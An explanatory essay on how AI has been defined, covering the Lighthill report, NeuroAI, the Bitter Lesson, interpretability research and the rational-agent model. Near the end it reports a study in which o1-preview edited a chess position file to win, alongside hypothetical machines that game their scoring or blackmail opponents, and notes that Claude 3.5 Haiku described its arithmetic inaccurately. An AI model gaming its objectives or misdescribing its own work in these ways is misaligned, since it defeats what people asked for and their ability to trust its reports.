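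4. Researchers should choose problems that test those processes and representations. A game can be a good choice for this purpose even if nobody needs a machine to play it.

If these ideas are right, a chess program or a block-stacking program is an experiment, and it doesn't need a practical use any more than a laboratory test does. In *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), his notes for a televised debate with Lighthill, McCarthy asked whether Lighthill would want geneticists to work on elephants.

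McCarthy also replied that the automatic landing system worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight, clear runway. He said a machine would need AI to land on an unprepared dirt strip that it had to find by sight and that might have cows on it. He thought that Lighthill, in complaining about hand-written knowledge, had missed one of the field's main problems, which was how to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all. Researchers needed to make progress on that before machines could learn much for themselves.

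He conceded, however, that AI had contributed little to neurophysiology, mostly by showing that some proposed mechanisms would not work. He explained this with Minsky's 1954 dissertation, which showed that almost any proposed model of a neuron could serve as a building block for any computation, so knowing how a single neuron works would not reveal what kind of thinking a brain does. By his own account, much of the work in B was also not yet the science he was defending, because his colleagues had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone programs a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining which mechanisms made it possible.

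Lighthill and McCarthy also disagreed about how long to wait for results. In June 1973 (AIAI, *BBC TV*, 2017), they debated the report at the Royal Institution in London. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), McCarthy recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence in fluids for 100 years without fully understanding it. He recalled that Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC cut the exchange, so the story depends on McCarthy's memory. If it is accurate, Lighthill held AI to the same strict standard as his own subject.

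### Testing McCarthy's claim on chess

McCarthy's second idea most directly separates AI from biology, and he illustrated it with chess. He wrote that the game seems to require look-ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". A player has to consider a branching tree of possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those.

The chess programs of the time gave him some support. Like Lighthill, the first chess programmers had assumed that a program's skill lay mainly in its evaluation function, but experiments showed that the choice of which branches to examine mattered more. A program's mistakes usually came from failing to examine an important line of play, and less often from misjudging the position at the end of one. Chess has far too many possible continuations for a person or a 1970s computer to examine them all, so both have to be selective.

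In 1974, McCarthy thought that master-level play would require a chess program to recognise the patterns that players call chess ideas, and probably to divide a position into parts, analyse them separately and combine the results. In his 2007 article, he reported that programs had reached grandmaster level without being able to divide positions in this way. They treated the position as a whole and compensated with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions of times as much in the case of IBM's Deep Blue.

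His claim is therefore too strong as stated. Human and machine players both needed look-ahead in chess, but the machine's speed determined how much look-ahead it used and which other mechanisms it could do without. Solvers with different resources can meet the same problem's requirements in different ways.

This weakens McCarthy's case for a separate science less than it might seem to. Chess turned out to have at least two good methods of play, and someone has to explain why one needs so much more computation than the other. An engineer in category A who only wants to win has no reason to look into this, and a psychologist in category C studies only the method that people use. The question belongs to the kind of research that McCarthy said Lighthill had left out.

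### British funding after the report

Lighthill made no detailed recommendations about funding, but he predicted that over the next 25 years A and C would move closer to their neighbouring fields, while B would lose first prestige and then funding, until AI split apart. Because he was writing for the body that awarded the grants, his forecast could have helped to bring about what it predicted.

British support for basic AI fell after the report, and Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that it "dried up quickly" as a result. Chilton Computing describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only after a review meeting in September 1982. That attempt became part of the Alvey Programme, which covered computing research nationally.

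The report's reputation may have influenced funding decisions more than its text did. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) drew on his experience as a civil servant who had sat on a research funding board. He compared its members to a jury that has no settled opinion and is grateful when somebody expresses a strong one. He thought that most people in the scientific establishment had not read the report, but that knowing it was unfavourable was enough to tip their decisions against AI in general. Lighthill himself, however, had seen definite promise in A and C.

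It is hard to say how much would have gone differently without Lighthill. Even Sutherland, who defended basic AI research, wrote in August 1972 that Britain had little first-class work in it and that much of this work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million straight away. Michie rejected this judgement of British research. Bushell describes friction in the Edinburgh department over administration and access to computers, and one of its leading members, the psychologist Richard Gregory, left in 1970, before the council commissioned the report. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that the changes following his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish.

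Agar notes that people have considered the report a major cause of the slowdown later called an "AI winter". He mainly reinterprets why Lighthill wrote what he did, and he holds the council partly responsible for the report's direction. If the council already doubted AI, the report may have justified a decision the council was inclined to make anyway.

The case for a worldwide decline is much weaker. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, rejects it in *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM. In a set of lecture slides, he notes that membership of the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership figures do not measure grants, especially British ones, but these are hard to reconcile with a general decline in the field. In 1990, McCarthy thought the report had probably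 done little harm except to Britain's competitive position. He blamed the American shift towards short-term projects on the Mansfield Amendment, a law of the early 1970s that restricted the US Defense Department to research with direct military relevance.

### McCarthy's two lines of research

McCarthy continued to distinguish AI from biology but came to describe them as two approaches to the same goal. His online post *AI as CS and the scientific epistemology of the common sense world* (McCarthy, 1988) listed three ways to study intelligence: through the physiology of the brain, psychology, and the tasks involved in achieving goals in the everyday world. He expected all three to succeed eventually, with whichever succeeded first helping to finish the others.

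In 2007, he reduced these to two main lines of research. The biological line starts from the fact that humans are intelligent and imitates their psychology or physiology. The other, which he called "phenomenal", studies common-sense facts about the world and the problems it poses for achieving goals. This line follows from his definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals. He described the two as being in a race in which both seemed to be moving slowly.

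Researchers in Lighthill's category C build models to explain a nervous system, so a model fails if it does not match the experimental data. Researchers in McCarthy's biological line instead borrow from nervous systems to build an intelligent machine, and they can drop any feature that does not help. Lighthill had no separate category for this kind of borrowing.

Lam reported that by the late 1980s computer scientists were building networks of simple processors, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learned to match patterns by adjusting the strength of their connections. Lighthill had expected computer models to help psychologists and neurobiologists, but had not predicted that engineers would take ideas from the nervous system. But McCarthy observed in 1990 that although such networks began with a metaphor from neurophysiology, their learning methods came from mathematics, not from observing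 the brain.

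## Biology as a model for AI research today

McCarthy's biological line of research still has supporters, and biology has also become a source of methods. Some researchers study trained neural networks, the modern form of the learning networks that Lam described, much as biologists study organisms, because the networks' inner workings develop through training and are not written by programmers. This approach does not require believing that the networks resemble brains.

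### The NeuroAI proposal

*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) is a prominent proposal to take designs from biology. In it, 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers, including the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, asked governments and industry to invest in NeuroAI, the field where neuroscience and AI meet. They argued that AI owes some of its main techniques to research on animals. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, go back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, goes back to experiments on how animals learn.

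Their case for borrowing more from biology is based on evolution. Animals have been evolving perception and movement for over 500 million years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. The group inferred that most of the work of building general intelligence is matching what animals can do, and that the remaining step to human level would be considerably smaller. That inference looks weaker now than it did in 2023, because language models have become much better at reasoning without first acquiring an animal's skills. Engineers therefore don't have to follow the order of evolution.

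The proposal's goal is an "embodied Turing test". An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the living animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Researchers would work up from worms through flies, fish and rodents to primates, because neuroscientists already have detailed records of how these animals behave and how their bodies and brains work.

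The proposal's abstract requires skill "akin to" the animal's, but its definition requires behaviour that nobody can tell apart from the animal's. An artificial beaver that built better dams than any real beaver would meet the first standard but fail the second. Human-level and human-like intelligence differ in the same way. Hayes and Ford had complained that Turing's game could not give credit for a dog's abilities, but this test does.

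Zador and colleagues also wanted new training programmes, more basic research on neural computation and a shared computing platform, which they compared to a particle accelerator. The US National Institutes of Health held a NeuroAI workshop in 2024, where embodiment was a central theme, according to The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*. The large shared effort seems to have been slower to begin. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues were still suggesting the particle physics laboratory CERN as a model for one.

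### A virtual rat and a simulated fly

The virtual rat illustrates progress on the embodied test. Early versions learned to solve tasks by reinforcement learning but moved unnaturally. A 2024 version could only imitate recorded movements of real rats, but its internal activity matched activity in two movement areas of the rats' brains.

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), from a team that includes authors of the 2023 proposal, describes a system called SCAMPER that can also pursue goals. Its training has four stages:

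1. A network learns to reproduce recorded rat movements in a physics simulator.
2. A second network learns to produce the same movements from short internal codes, so that a later controller can choose a code without working out every joint.
3. A further component learns the range of movements that a rat might make from a given posture. Sampling from it makes the virtual rat explore in a natural way.
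4. A controller learns a task from rewards, and learns when to pursue the goal and when to explore.

The team compared the result with real rats on 18 measurements of gait. On average, SCAMPER differed from the rats by 0.59 standard deviations when walking, 1.19 when trotting and 1.91 when galloping. The recordings it learned from contained no trotting or galloping. A controller that learned from rewards alone differed by 3.44, 11.01 and 5.91. That controller also reached the target speeds, the only thing it was rewarded for, so it did well by a goal-based standard but badly by the standard of the embodied Turing test.

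SCAMPER is still far from passing. It learned from a single hour of recordings of a rat walking, rearing, sitting still and grooming. It cannot see or hear, and its joints are moved by motors rather than muscles. Matching gait statistics is also much easier than being indistinguishable from a rat.

The researcher Alex Wissner-Gross made a bolder claim about a simulated fly, describing a video of it as "a copy of a biological brain", wired from electron microscope data and moving a virtual body (Tangermann, 2026, *Researchers Upload Fly’s Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*). A wiring diagram does not contain everything such a copy would need. In *The embodied brain*, a review of simulated animals, Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) point out that modellers often have to leave important properties of the body as adjustable numbers because those properties are hard to measure. A video also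 does not measure how closely the simulated fly's movements match a real fly's.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test, which would also require a model's internal activity to match a brain's as closely as one individual's brain matches another's. This requirement suits models of the nervous system, which Lighthill put in a separate category in 1973, but it is of no use to an engineer who only wants a capable robot.

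In a statement for the report by Fellous and colleagues, Zador wrote that animals "from ants to octopuses" move and handle objects far better than robots can. The report also proposes that general intelligence requires a body, partly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But those agents are also all made of living cells, which hardly anyone in AI considers a requirement.

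### The Bitter Lesson

The main argument against building knowledge about minds into machines comes from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use computation had proved the most effective by a large margin. He singled out two such methods, search and learning. During a single project, the available computing power hardly changes, so researchers improve their programs by adding what they know about the problem. Over a longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake those that rely on this built-in knowledge.

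*The Bitter Lesson* gives chess as one example. Most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Another example is vision, where convolutional networks outperformed programs with hand-written rules for detecting edges. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that researchers should build in only methods for discovering that complexity.

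Zador and colleagues count convolutional networks as a success for neuroscience, while Sutton counts them as a success for learning with few assumptions. Both are partly right. The designers borrowed a general layout, in which the same small detectors scan every part of an image, and left the network to learn from examples what to detect. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton published within a week, Brooks (2019) pointed out that people had designed that layout so that the network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton's argument is strong against copying what a brain knows but much weaker against copying how it is organised or how it learns, and his own field came from the study of animal learning.

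Zador and colleagues argue that, because of evolution, animals are born with most of the skills they need or learn them quickly, so copying their neural circuits could save a great deal of training. A supporter of Sutton could reply that evolution was itself an enormous search, and that cheap computation may let machines repeat the useful parts. In the virtual rat experiment, only SCAMPER reliably learned, within the training budget, to rear up to a high target and hold the position, and only SCAMPER found food far from its starting point. This is some evidence for borrowing from animals when computation is limited, a situation Sutton considers misleading. The experiment does not show whether the controller without recordings would catch up if it had a thousand times the budget.

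Comparisons of energy use raise the same difficulty. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years. But the brain's figure leaves out the energy used over the course of its evolution.

Zador and colleagues also answered the comparison with flight, which Hayes and Ford had used against imitation. They wrote that aeronautical engineers are not trying to achieve bird-level flight, whereas many AI researchers are trying to achieve human-level intelligence. Anyone who wanted an aircraft to fly through dense forest and land on a branch would do well to study birds. This is a good reply, but it makes the case for copying biology depend on the goal, so the case is strong for a robot that has to climb over rubble but weak for a program that proves theorems.

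Ali Minai, an engineer who contributed to the report by Fellous and colleagues, gave a different reason for imitating nature. He called the "learning and search are all you need" approach an improvement on hand-written logic, but too narrow. He wants machines to think as much like humans as possible, because he thinks a shared language is not enough for mutual understanding. Sutton's essay does not address this argument, since it is about which methods perform best.

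### Studying a language model as an organism

Sutton's advice also leads to the second use of biology. Researchers who build in only a method of learning end up with a system without knowing how it works. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post for general readers, that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

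In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They compared training to evolution, since both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms, and likened their tools to a microscope. A single unit in a language model usually does many unrelated jobs, so the team trained a replacement model that approximately reproduces the original's activity using 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. The researchers compared features to cells, but warned against taking this literally because a feature is much less well defined than a cell.

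For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method in full. A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, the researchers suppressed or activated features in the original model and observed the effects. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced its Texas features with California features, and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

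### How the model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two paths at once. When it adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the total, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path handles only the last digit and works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

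The researchers then asked the model how it had calculated the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They traced how the model produced 95 in this longer exchange and found the same features as before, so it had not used the method it described.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whose writers presumably did carry the 1, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever connections helped it predict the right number. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the calculation. An interrogator in Turing's game would mistake the explanation for a person's, but the calculation resembles a person's only in using a memorised table for single digits.

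The team ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to see what each feature responded to. They also found the "6 plus 9" feature active in text that contains no sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication, because the year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers that both end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is better evidence than the graph alone, because they intervened in the original model and the last digit changed as the hypothesis predicted.

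The method has serious limits, which the researchers acknowledge. It gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among these successes. The replacement model does not fully reproduce the original, and it copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them. There is good evidence that the two paths are part of how the model adds, but because of these limits, there may be others.

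*Skill Path*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, criticises circuit graphs more generally, arguing that they lose causal links between connected parts and pick up effects unrelated to the skill in question. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, treats parts of a circuit as logic gates to work out when a description is complete. In an OR gate, either of two parts is enough to produce an answer, so disabling one of them changes nothing, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that it does nothing. The paper therefore combines experiments that disrupt parts with experiments that restore them.

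### What biologists and computer scientists ask

In 1963, the biologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions: what mechanism causes it, what function it serves, how it develops during an individual's life and how it evolved. The *Research Program* of Science of Intelligence (SCIoI), a research cluster in Berlin, applies these questions to AI systems, which it treats as "artificial species" to compare with one another and with animals. Computer scientists usually start from the problem to be solved instead. The table applies both approaches to addition.

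| Field | Subject | Question about a model that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mechanism | Which internal steps turn 36 and 59 into 95? |
| Biology | Development | When did those steps appear in training, and what data produced them? |
| Biology | Comparison | Do other models, or people, add in the same way? |
| Computer science | Problem structure | What does any method of addition have to keep track of? |
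| Computer science | Correctness | Does the method work for every pair of numbers? |
| Computer science | Cost | How much more work do longer numbers take? |

An attribution graph for one sum answers the first question but does not establish correctness. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add six-digit numbers, worked out the algorithm it had learned and verified that it was correct. They then copied the adder into a new network, which they trained mostly on subtraction. The new network used the copied circuits for both addition and subtraction.

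The structure of the problem also shows why Haiku's two paths might not work for longer numbers. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the estimate has to fall within 5 of the true total to pick out the right one. An error of 5 is about 2.5% of the largest sum of two two-digit numbers, but only about 0.00025% of the largest sum of two six-digit numbers. Making an estimate that precise is hardly easier than adding exactly. Any exact method, whether used by a child, a calculator or a neural network, has to handle carries, because adding 1 to 999,999 changes every digit. This fits McCarthy's claim that a process depends mainly on the problem.

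The two approaches lead to the same research when the question is about mechanism. Quirke and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues both had to examine the inner workings of a trained network, although the first group wanted a component they could trust and the second wanted to understand a model already in use. Both approaches are also concerned with cost. UT Austin's computer science course page *Artificial Intelligence as Science* describes intelligence as "computation in the service of life" and notes that many compromises between intelligence and cost can survive, from insects to humans. AI systems are also convenient to study because, as SCIoI points out, experimenters can inspect their internal states and run experiments that would be impossible or unethical with animals.

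Computer scientists and biologists differ in how much they care about a system's history and whether it works correctly. Someone who has proved that an adder always works does not need to know how it came to work, but for a biologist its history is part of the explanation. A biologist also has no reason to prefer a model that adds correctly, and may learn more from one that makes mistakes. Computer scientists compare algorithms, regardless of what runs them, while Lindsey and colleagues took the biological approach of comparing models, and found that features shared between human languages were more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

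SCIoI's definition of intelligence reflects its preference for mechanism. An agent is intelligent in a particular ecological niche if it produces its behaviour by using principles relevant to that niche. These principles must also hold across different tasks, environments and species. Two machines that behaved identically could therefore be classified differently if one relied on such principles and the other on an enormous table of stored responses. Under a goal-based definition, they would be classified alike, provided that both kept achieving their goals.

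## The rational agent in Russell and Norvig's textbook

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their textbook around the rational agent, the most influential goal-based definition of intelligence. It belongs under ideal behaviour in their four-cell grid. Universities still teach it. In the University of Basel course *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Helmert (2026) describes AI systems as systems that act rationally.

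### Percepts, knowledge, actions and a performance measure

An agent is anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* applies this definition to people, robots and software. A program may sense keystrokes or network packets and act by writing files or displaying text. A percept is what the agent perceives at one moment.

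Which action is rational depends on four things:

- what the agent has perceived so far
- what it already knows about its environment
- which actions it can take
- the performance measure, which is the standard for scoring its results

A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected score, given its percepts and its prior knowledge.

The performance measure comes from outside the agent and scores the state of the environment, such as how clean a floor is. In the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) insisted that outside observers should set it, because some agents would delude themselves about how well they had done. The agent does not have to contain the measure. For example, a calculator finds square roots accurately without storing a description of what makes an answer accurate. The definition also does not specify how the agent works inside.

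### A robot choosing between two routes

Suppose that a hospital robot has to take a parcel to another ward, and that its performance measure is 100 points minus one for every minute the trip takes. The ramp always takes 10 minutes. The lift takes 4 minutes when it is quiet and 30 when it is crowded, and the robot knows from earlier trips that it is crowded 10% of the time. The expected score of an action *a* is

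*E*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *P*(*s* | *e*, *a*) × *U*(*s*)

Here *s* is a possible outcome, *U*(*s*) is its score, and *P*(*s* | *e*, *a*) is its probability if the agent takes action *a*, given the evidence *e* from its percepts and prior knowledge. The expected score is 90 for the ramp and 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4 for the lift, so a rational robot takes the lift.

If the lift turns out to be crowded, the robot scores 70, 20 points less than it would have scored on the ramp, but its choice was still rational. Russell and Norvig make the same point with a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that falls off an airliner at 33,000 feet. Someone with radar for detecting falling doors would have done better, but would not have been more rational. Russell and Norvig judge agents by expected results because nobody could build an agent that always takes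 the action that turns out best.

This does not excuse an agent for failing to look. Stepping into a busy road without looking is irrational even if the person has not perceived a lorry, because the risk is too great and looking first would improve the expected result. If the robot can check in one minute whether the lift is crowded, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 89 = 94.4, so it should check.

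The rational choice also changes with the performance measure. Suppose the parcel contains blood for an operation, a delivery that takes more than 15 minutes loses another 100 points, and the robot cannot check. The lift's expected score drops to 83.4, and the ramp becomes the rational choice.

### Why Russell and Norvig preferred this to imitation

*What Is AI?*, from the textbook's fourth edition, gives two advantages of the rational-agent definition. First, it covers more than correct reasoning. Pulling away from a hot stove by reflex works better than working out what to do, and the definition counts that reflex as rational. Second, researchers can sometimes prove that a design meets the standard of rationality.

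Their vacuum-cleaner example shows what such a proof involves. The cleaner works in a world of two squares and earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps. It cannot see the other square, and clean squares stay clean. Its rule is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one. Russell and Norvig ask students to prove that no other agent has a higher expected score. If the cleaner lost a point for every move, the same rule would be irrational, because the cleaner would keep moving back and forth after both squares were clean. It is hard to imagine a similar proof that a machine cleans the way a person does.

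Russell also sees no reason to treat people as the ideal. In *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017), he said that a lot of what humans do results from evolutionary accident, and that there may be better ways to configure a brain.

The definition also connects AI with older subjects. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it from Aristotle's remarks on choosing means to an end, through Antoine Arnauld's 17th-century proposal to maximise expected value, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 20th century, who showed that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a score, which economists call utility. Control engineers and statisticians optimise similar quantities, so AI researchers can borrow their methods.

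These are good reasons for an engineer to prefer rationality to imitation. But someone has to choose a performance measure before the mathematics can be applied, and the definition doesn't specify how to choose one.

### Bounded optimality

No real machine can be perfectly rational in a complicated environment. Russell and Norvig estimated in 1995 that a table listing the right response to every sequence of percepts in chess would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries. A program can calculate its responses instead, but that takes time. An essay published on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car. Deciding to do so is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

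Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore count the time an agent spends thinking as part of its behaviour. While its program calculates, the agent does nothing, which may be a mistake. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and lose on the clock. Working out which calculations are worth doing also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.

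Their solution is to look for the best program instead of the best action. Let *V* be the expected score over a set of environments **E**. A perfectly rational agent has the best of all possible functions *f* from percepts to actions:

*f*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*f*</sub> *V*(*f*, **E**)

A bounded-optimal agent has the best program *l* among those that its machine *M* can run, a set written *L*<sub>*M*</sub>:

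*l*<sub>opt</sub> = argmax<sub>*l* ∈ *L*<sub>*M*</sub></sub> *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

"Argmax" means the option that gives the highest value. The second problem always has a solution, because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected results under tournament conditions.

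Russell and Subramanian's main example is a mail-sorting machine, which has to read the address on each letter and choose a bin before the next letter arrives. The table uses figures from a small example in their paper, where the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The last column multiplies the value of each procedure's decision by the chance that the procedure finishes in time.

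| Procedure | Running time | Value of its decision | Expected score if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| B | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 |

Procedure C makes the best decisions but meets the deadline only 30% of the time, so B is a better program. Running A, B and C in order and using the best answer available at the deadline also scores 0.25, and no other sequence scores higher. On a machine twice as fast, C alone would score 0.455 and B alone 0.375. The best program therefore depends on the machine as well as the task.

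Some program can meet the standard of bounded optimality, but that program may be hard to find. Russell and Subramanian found optimal programs for simple machines like the mail sorter, but said they could not yet name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. The designers take on much of the machine's difficulty, and they have more time than a chess player but far more possibilities to search. Russell and Subramanian also suggested defining AI as the study of bounded optimality, a proposal that they said "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

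The idea has also changed how some researchers view human error. Russell noted that many now see apparent irrationality as the result of a well-designed program running on the brain's limited hardware. On this view, a person who forgets to carry a digit may be using a sensible method that sometimes fails.

### Schwitzgebel's objections

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel criticised the definition in an August 2025 blog post, *Defining "Artificial Intelligence"*. He quoted a sentence that many writers attribute to Russell and Norvig, which defines AI as designing and building intelligent agents that receive percepts and take actions affecting their environment. He could not find the sentence in his copy of the third edition, but percepts and actions are part of their definition of an agent.

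Schwitzgebel asked what counts as a percept or an action. Russell and Norvig use both words broadly, so a program that only reads and writes text has percepts and takes actions, and its environment does not have to be physical. This addresses the worry that the definition excludes software, but it also makes almost any input a percept and almost any output an action.

He also asked whether an AI could only reflect on its own internal states, with no outward behaviour. This objection is harder to answer. Russell and Subramanian allow an agent to take a "null action", so a system that thinks forever and does nothing could still count as an agent. But the performance measure scores the environment, so such a system would score the same as a computer that did no thinking. Russell and Norvig cannot easily fix this by scoring the system's thoughts, because they excluded the agent's own states from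 the measure to prevent self-deception. The definition therefore gives no way to identify intelligence that never affects anything, which is a gap in an account of what intelligence is, though it hardly matters to someone who wants to build a useful machine.

A definition based on thinking could include a system that thinks but does not act. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, suggests that rational AI needs only to represent knowledge, reason and learn. He regards perception and robotics as features of human-oriented AI. He acknowledges that a pocket calculator meets the first two requirements on a small scale, so the definition relies largely on learning to exclude simple devices.

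Schwitzgebel also objected that "designing and building" seems to exclude AI systems that evolve through reproduction and selection. This objection applies to the sentence he quoted but not to the definition of a rational agent, which does not mention where the agent came from. Russell and Norvig discuss beetles and wasps in their chapter on agents.

### Very simple controllers

Schwitzgebel warned that if intelligence is defined too broadly, even a flywheel is intelligent, because it stores and releases energy to smooth out changes in a machine's speed. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner is an even better example of the problem, because it is perfectly rational in its two-square world even though it follows a rule that fits in one sentence.

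Russell and Norvig reply that the idea of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. One could call a calculator an agent that displays 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand it. They see AI as the study of artefacts that have substantial computing power and must make non-trivial decisions. This is a sensible way to choose research topics, but it does not specify how much computing power is substantial or which decisions are non-trivial.

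Russell and Norvig also want agents to be autonomous, by which they mean able to learn from experience to make up for gaps or errors in their built-in knowledge. The sphex wasp lacks this ability. She drags a caterpillar to her burrow, then checks inside before bringing it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and will do so dozens of times. A flywheel does not learn either. But the vacuum cleaner is built with all the knowledge it needs about its small world, so a requirement to learn wherever learning would help does not exclude it.

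Bent (2025) proposes stricter requirements in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. These requirements exclude the flywheel and the vacuum cleaner. They also exclude any purely reactive system, even where reacting is the best thing to do, so they specify a kind of machine rather than how well it performs.

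Formal definitions of an agent are not necessarily stricter. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) discuss the Bellman equation, which values a state by the best available combination of immediate and later rewards. They point out that there are many trivial ways to satisfy it, and argue that a chatbot trained to maximise users' approval already counts as an agent by this standard.

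Rationality measures how well an agent does in a given environment, but a definition of intelligence also needs to account for how difficult that environment is. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, score an agent over many environments. Schwitzgebel prefers to call something AI if it is both artificial and intelligent, with vague boundaries for both words. His proposal is closer to ordinary usage, but an engineer could not use it to decide what to build.

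### The standard model and fixed objectives

Russell himself mainly criticizes the performance measure. He and Norvig had already warned in a footnote to the 1995 chapter that "you often get what you ask for". If people score a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up, a clever one will bring in more dirt each morning and clean it up. Russell and Norvig later advised designers to score what they want, such as a clean floor, instead of how they think the agent should behave.

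By the fourth edition, this advice no longer seemed enough. The textbook calls the usual approach, in which people give a machine a complete objective and the machine optimises it, the "standard model". This works in chess, because the rules supply the objective. Specifying a complete objective for a self-driving car is much harder. If safety were the only goal, the car would never leave the garage, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept for how much progress, and how much the car may annoy other drivers. Researchers can reset a system in the laboratory and correct a bad objective, but once the system is in use, its mistakes have real consequences, and a more intelligent system can do more harm.

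Even a chess machine is safe only while it cannot act outside the game. The fourth edition describes a hypothetical chess machine that blackmails its opponent or takes over extra computers because winning is its only objective.

In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, documented a milder case in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. The researchers told language models to win against a strong chess engine and let them run commands on the computer hosting the game. In some games, OpenAI's o1-preview edited the file that stored the position to give itself a winning one, and the engine resigned. o1-preview had achieved the stated objective without winning at chess in the ordinary sense. The older GPT-4o tried such methods only after the researchers told it that normal play would not work. The experiment gave the models an unusual opportunity to cheat, so it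 does not show how often they would cheat elsewhere.

### Russell's revised definition

Under the standard model, a machine is more intelligent the more its actions can be expected to achieve its own objectives. Russell instead wants beneficial machines, whose actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives. These machines would be uncertain what those objectives are, which would give them a reason to ask permission, learn from what people do and let people switch them off.

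For example, suppose the hospital robot could take a shortcut through a patient's room. It estimates an 80% chance that the shortcut would gain the staff 10 points and a 20% chance that it would disturb the patient and lose them 20. Taking the shortcut without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot asks first and goes only when the answer is yes, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. A robot that was certain the staff would approve would expect 10 points either way, so it would gain nothing by asking. The calculation assumes that asking loses no points and that the staff know the right answer.

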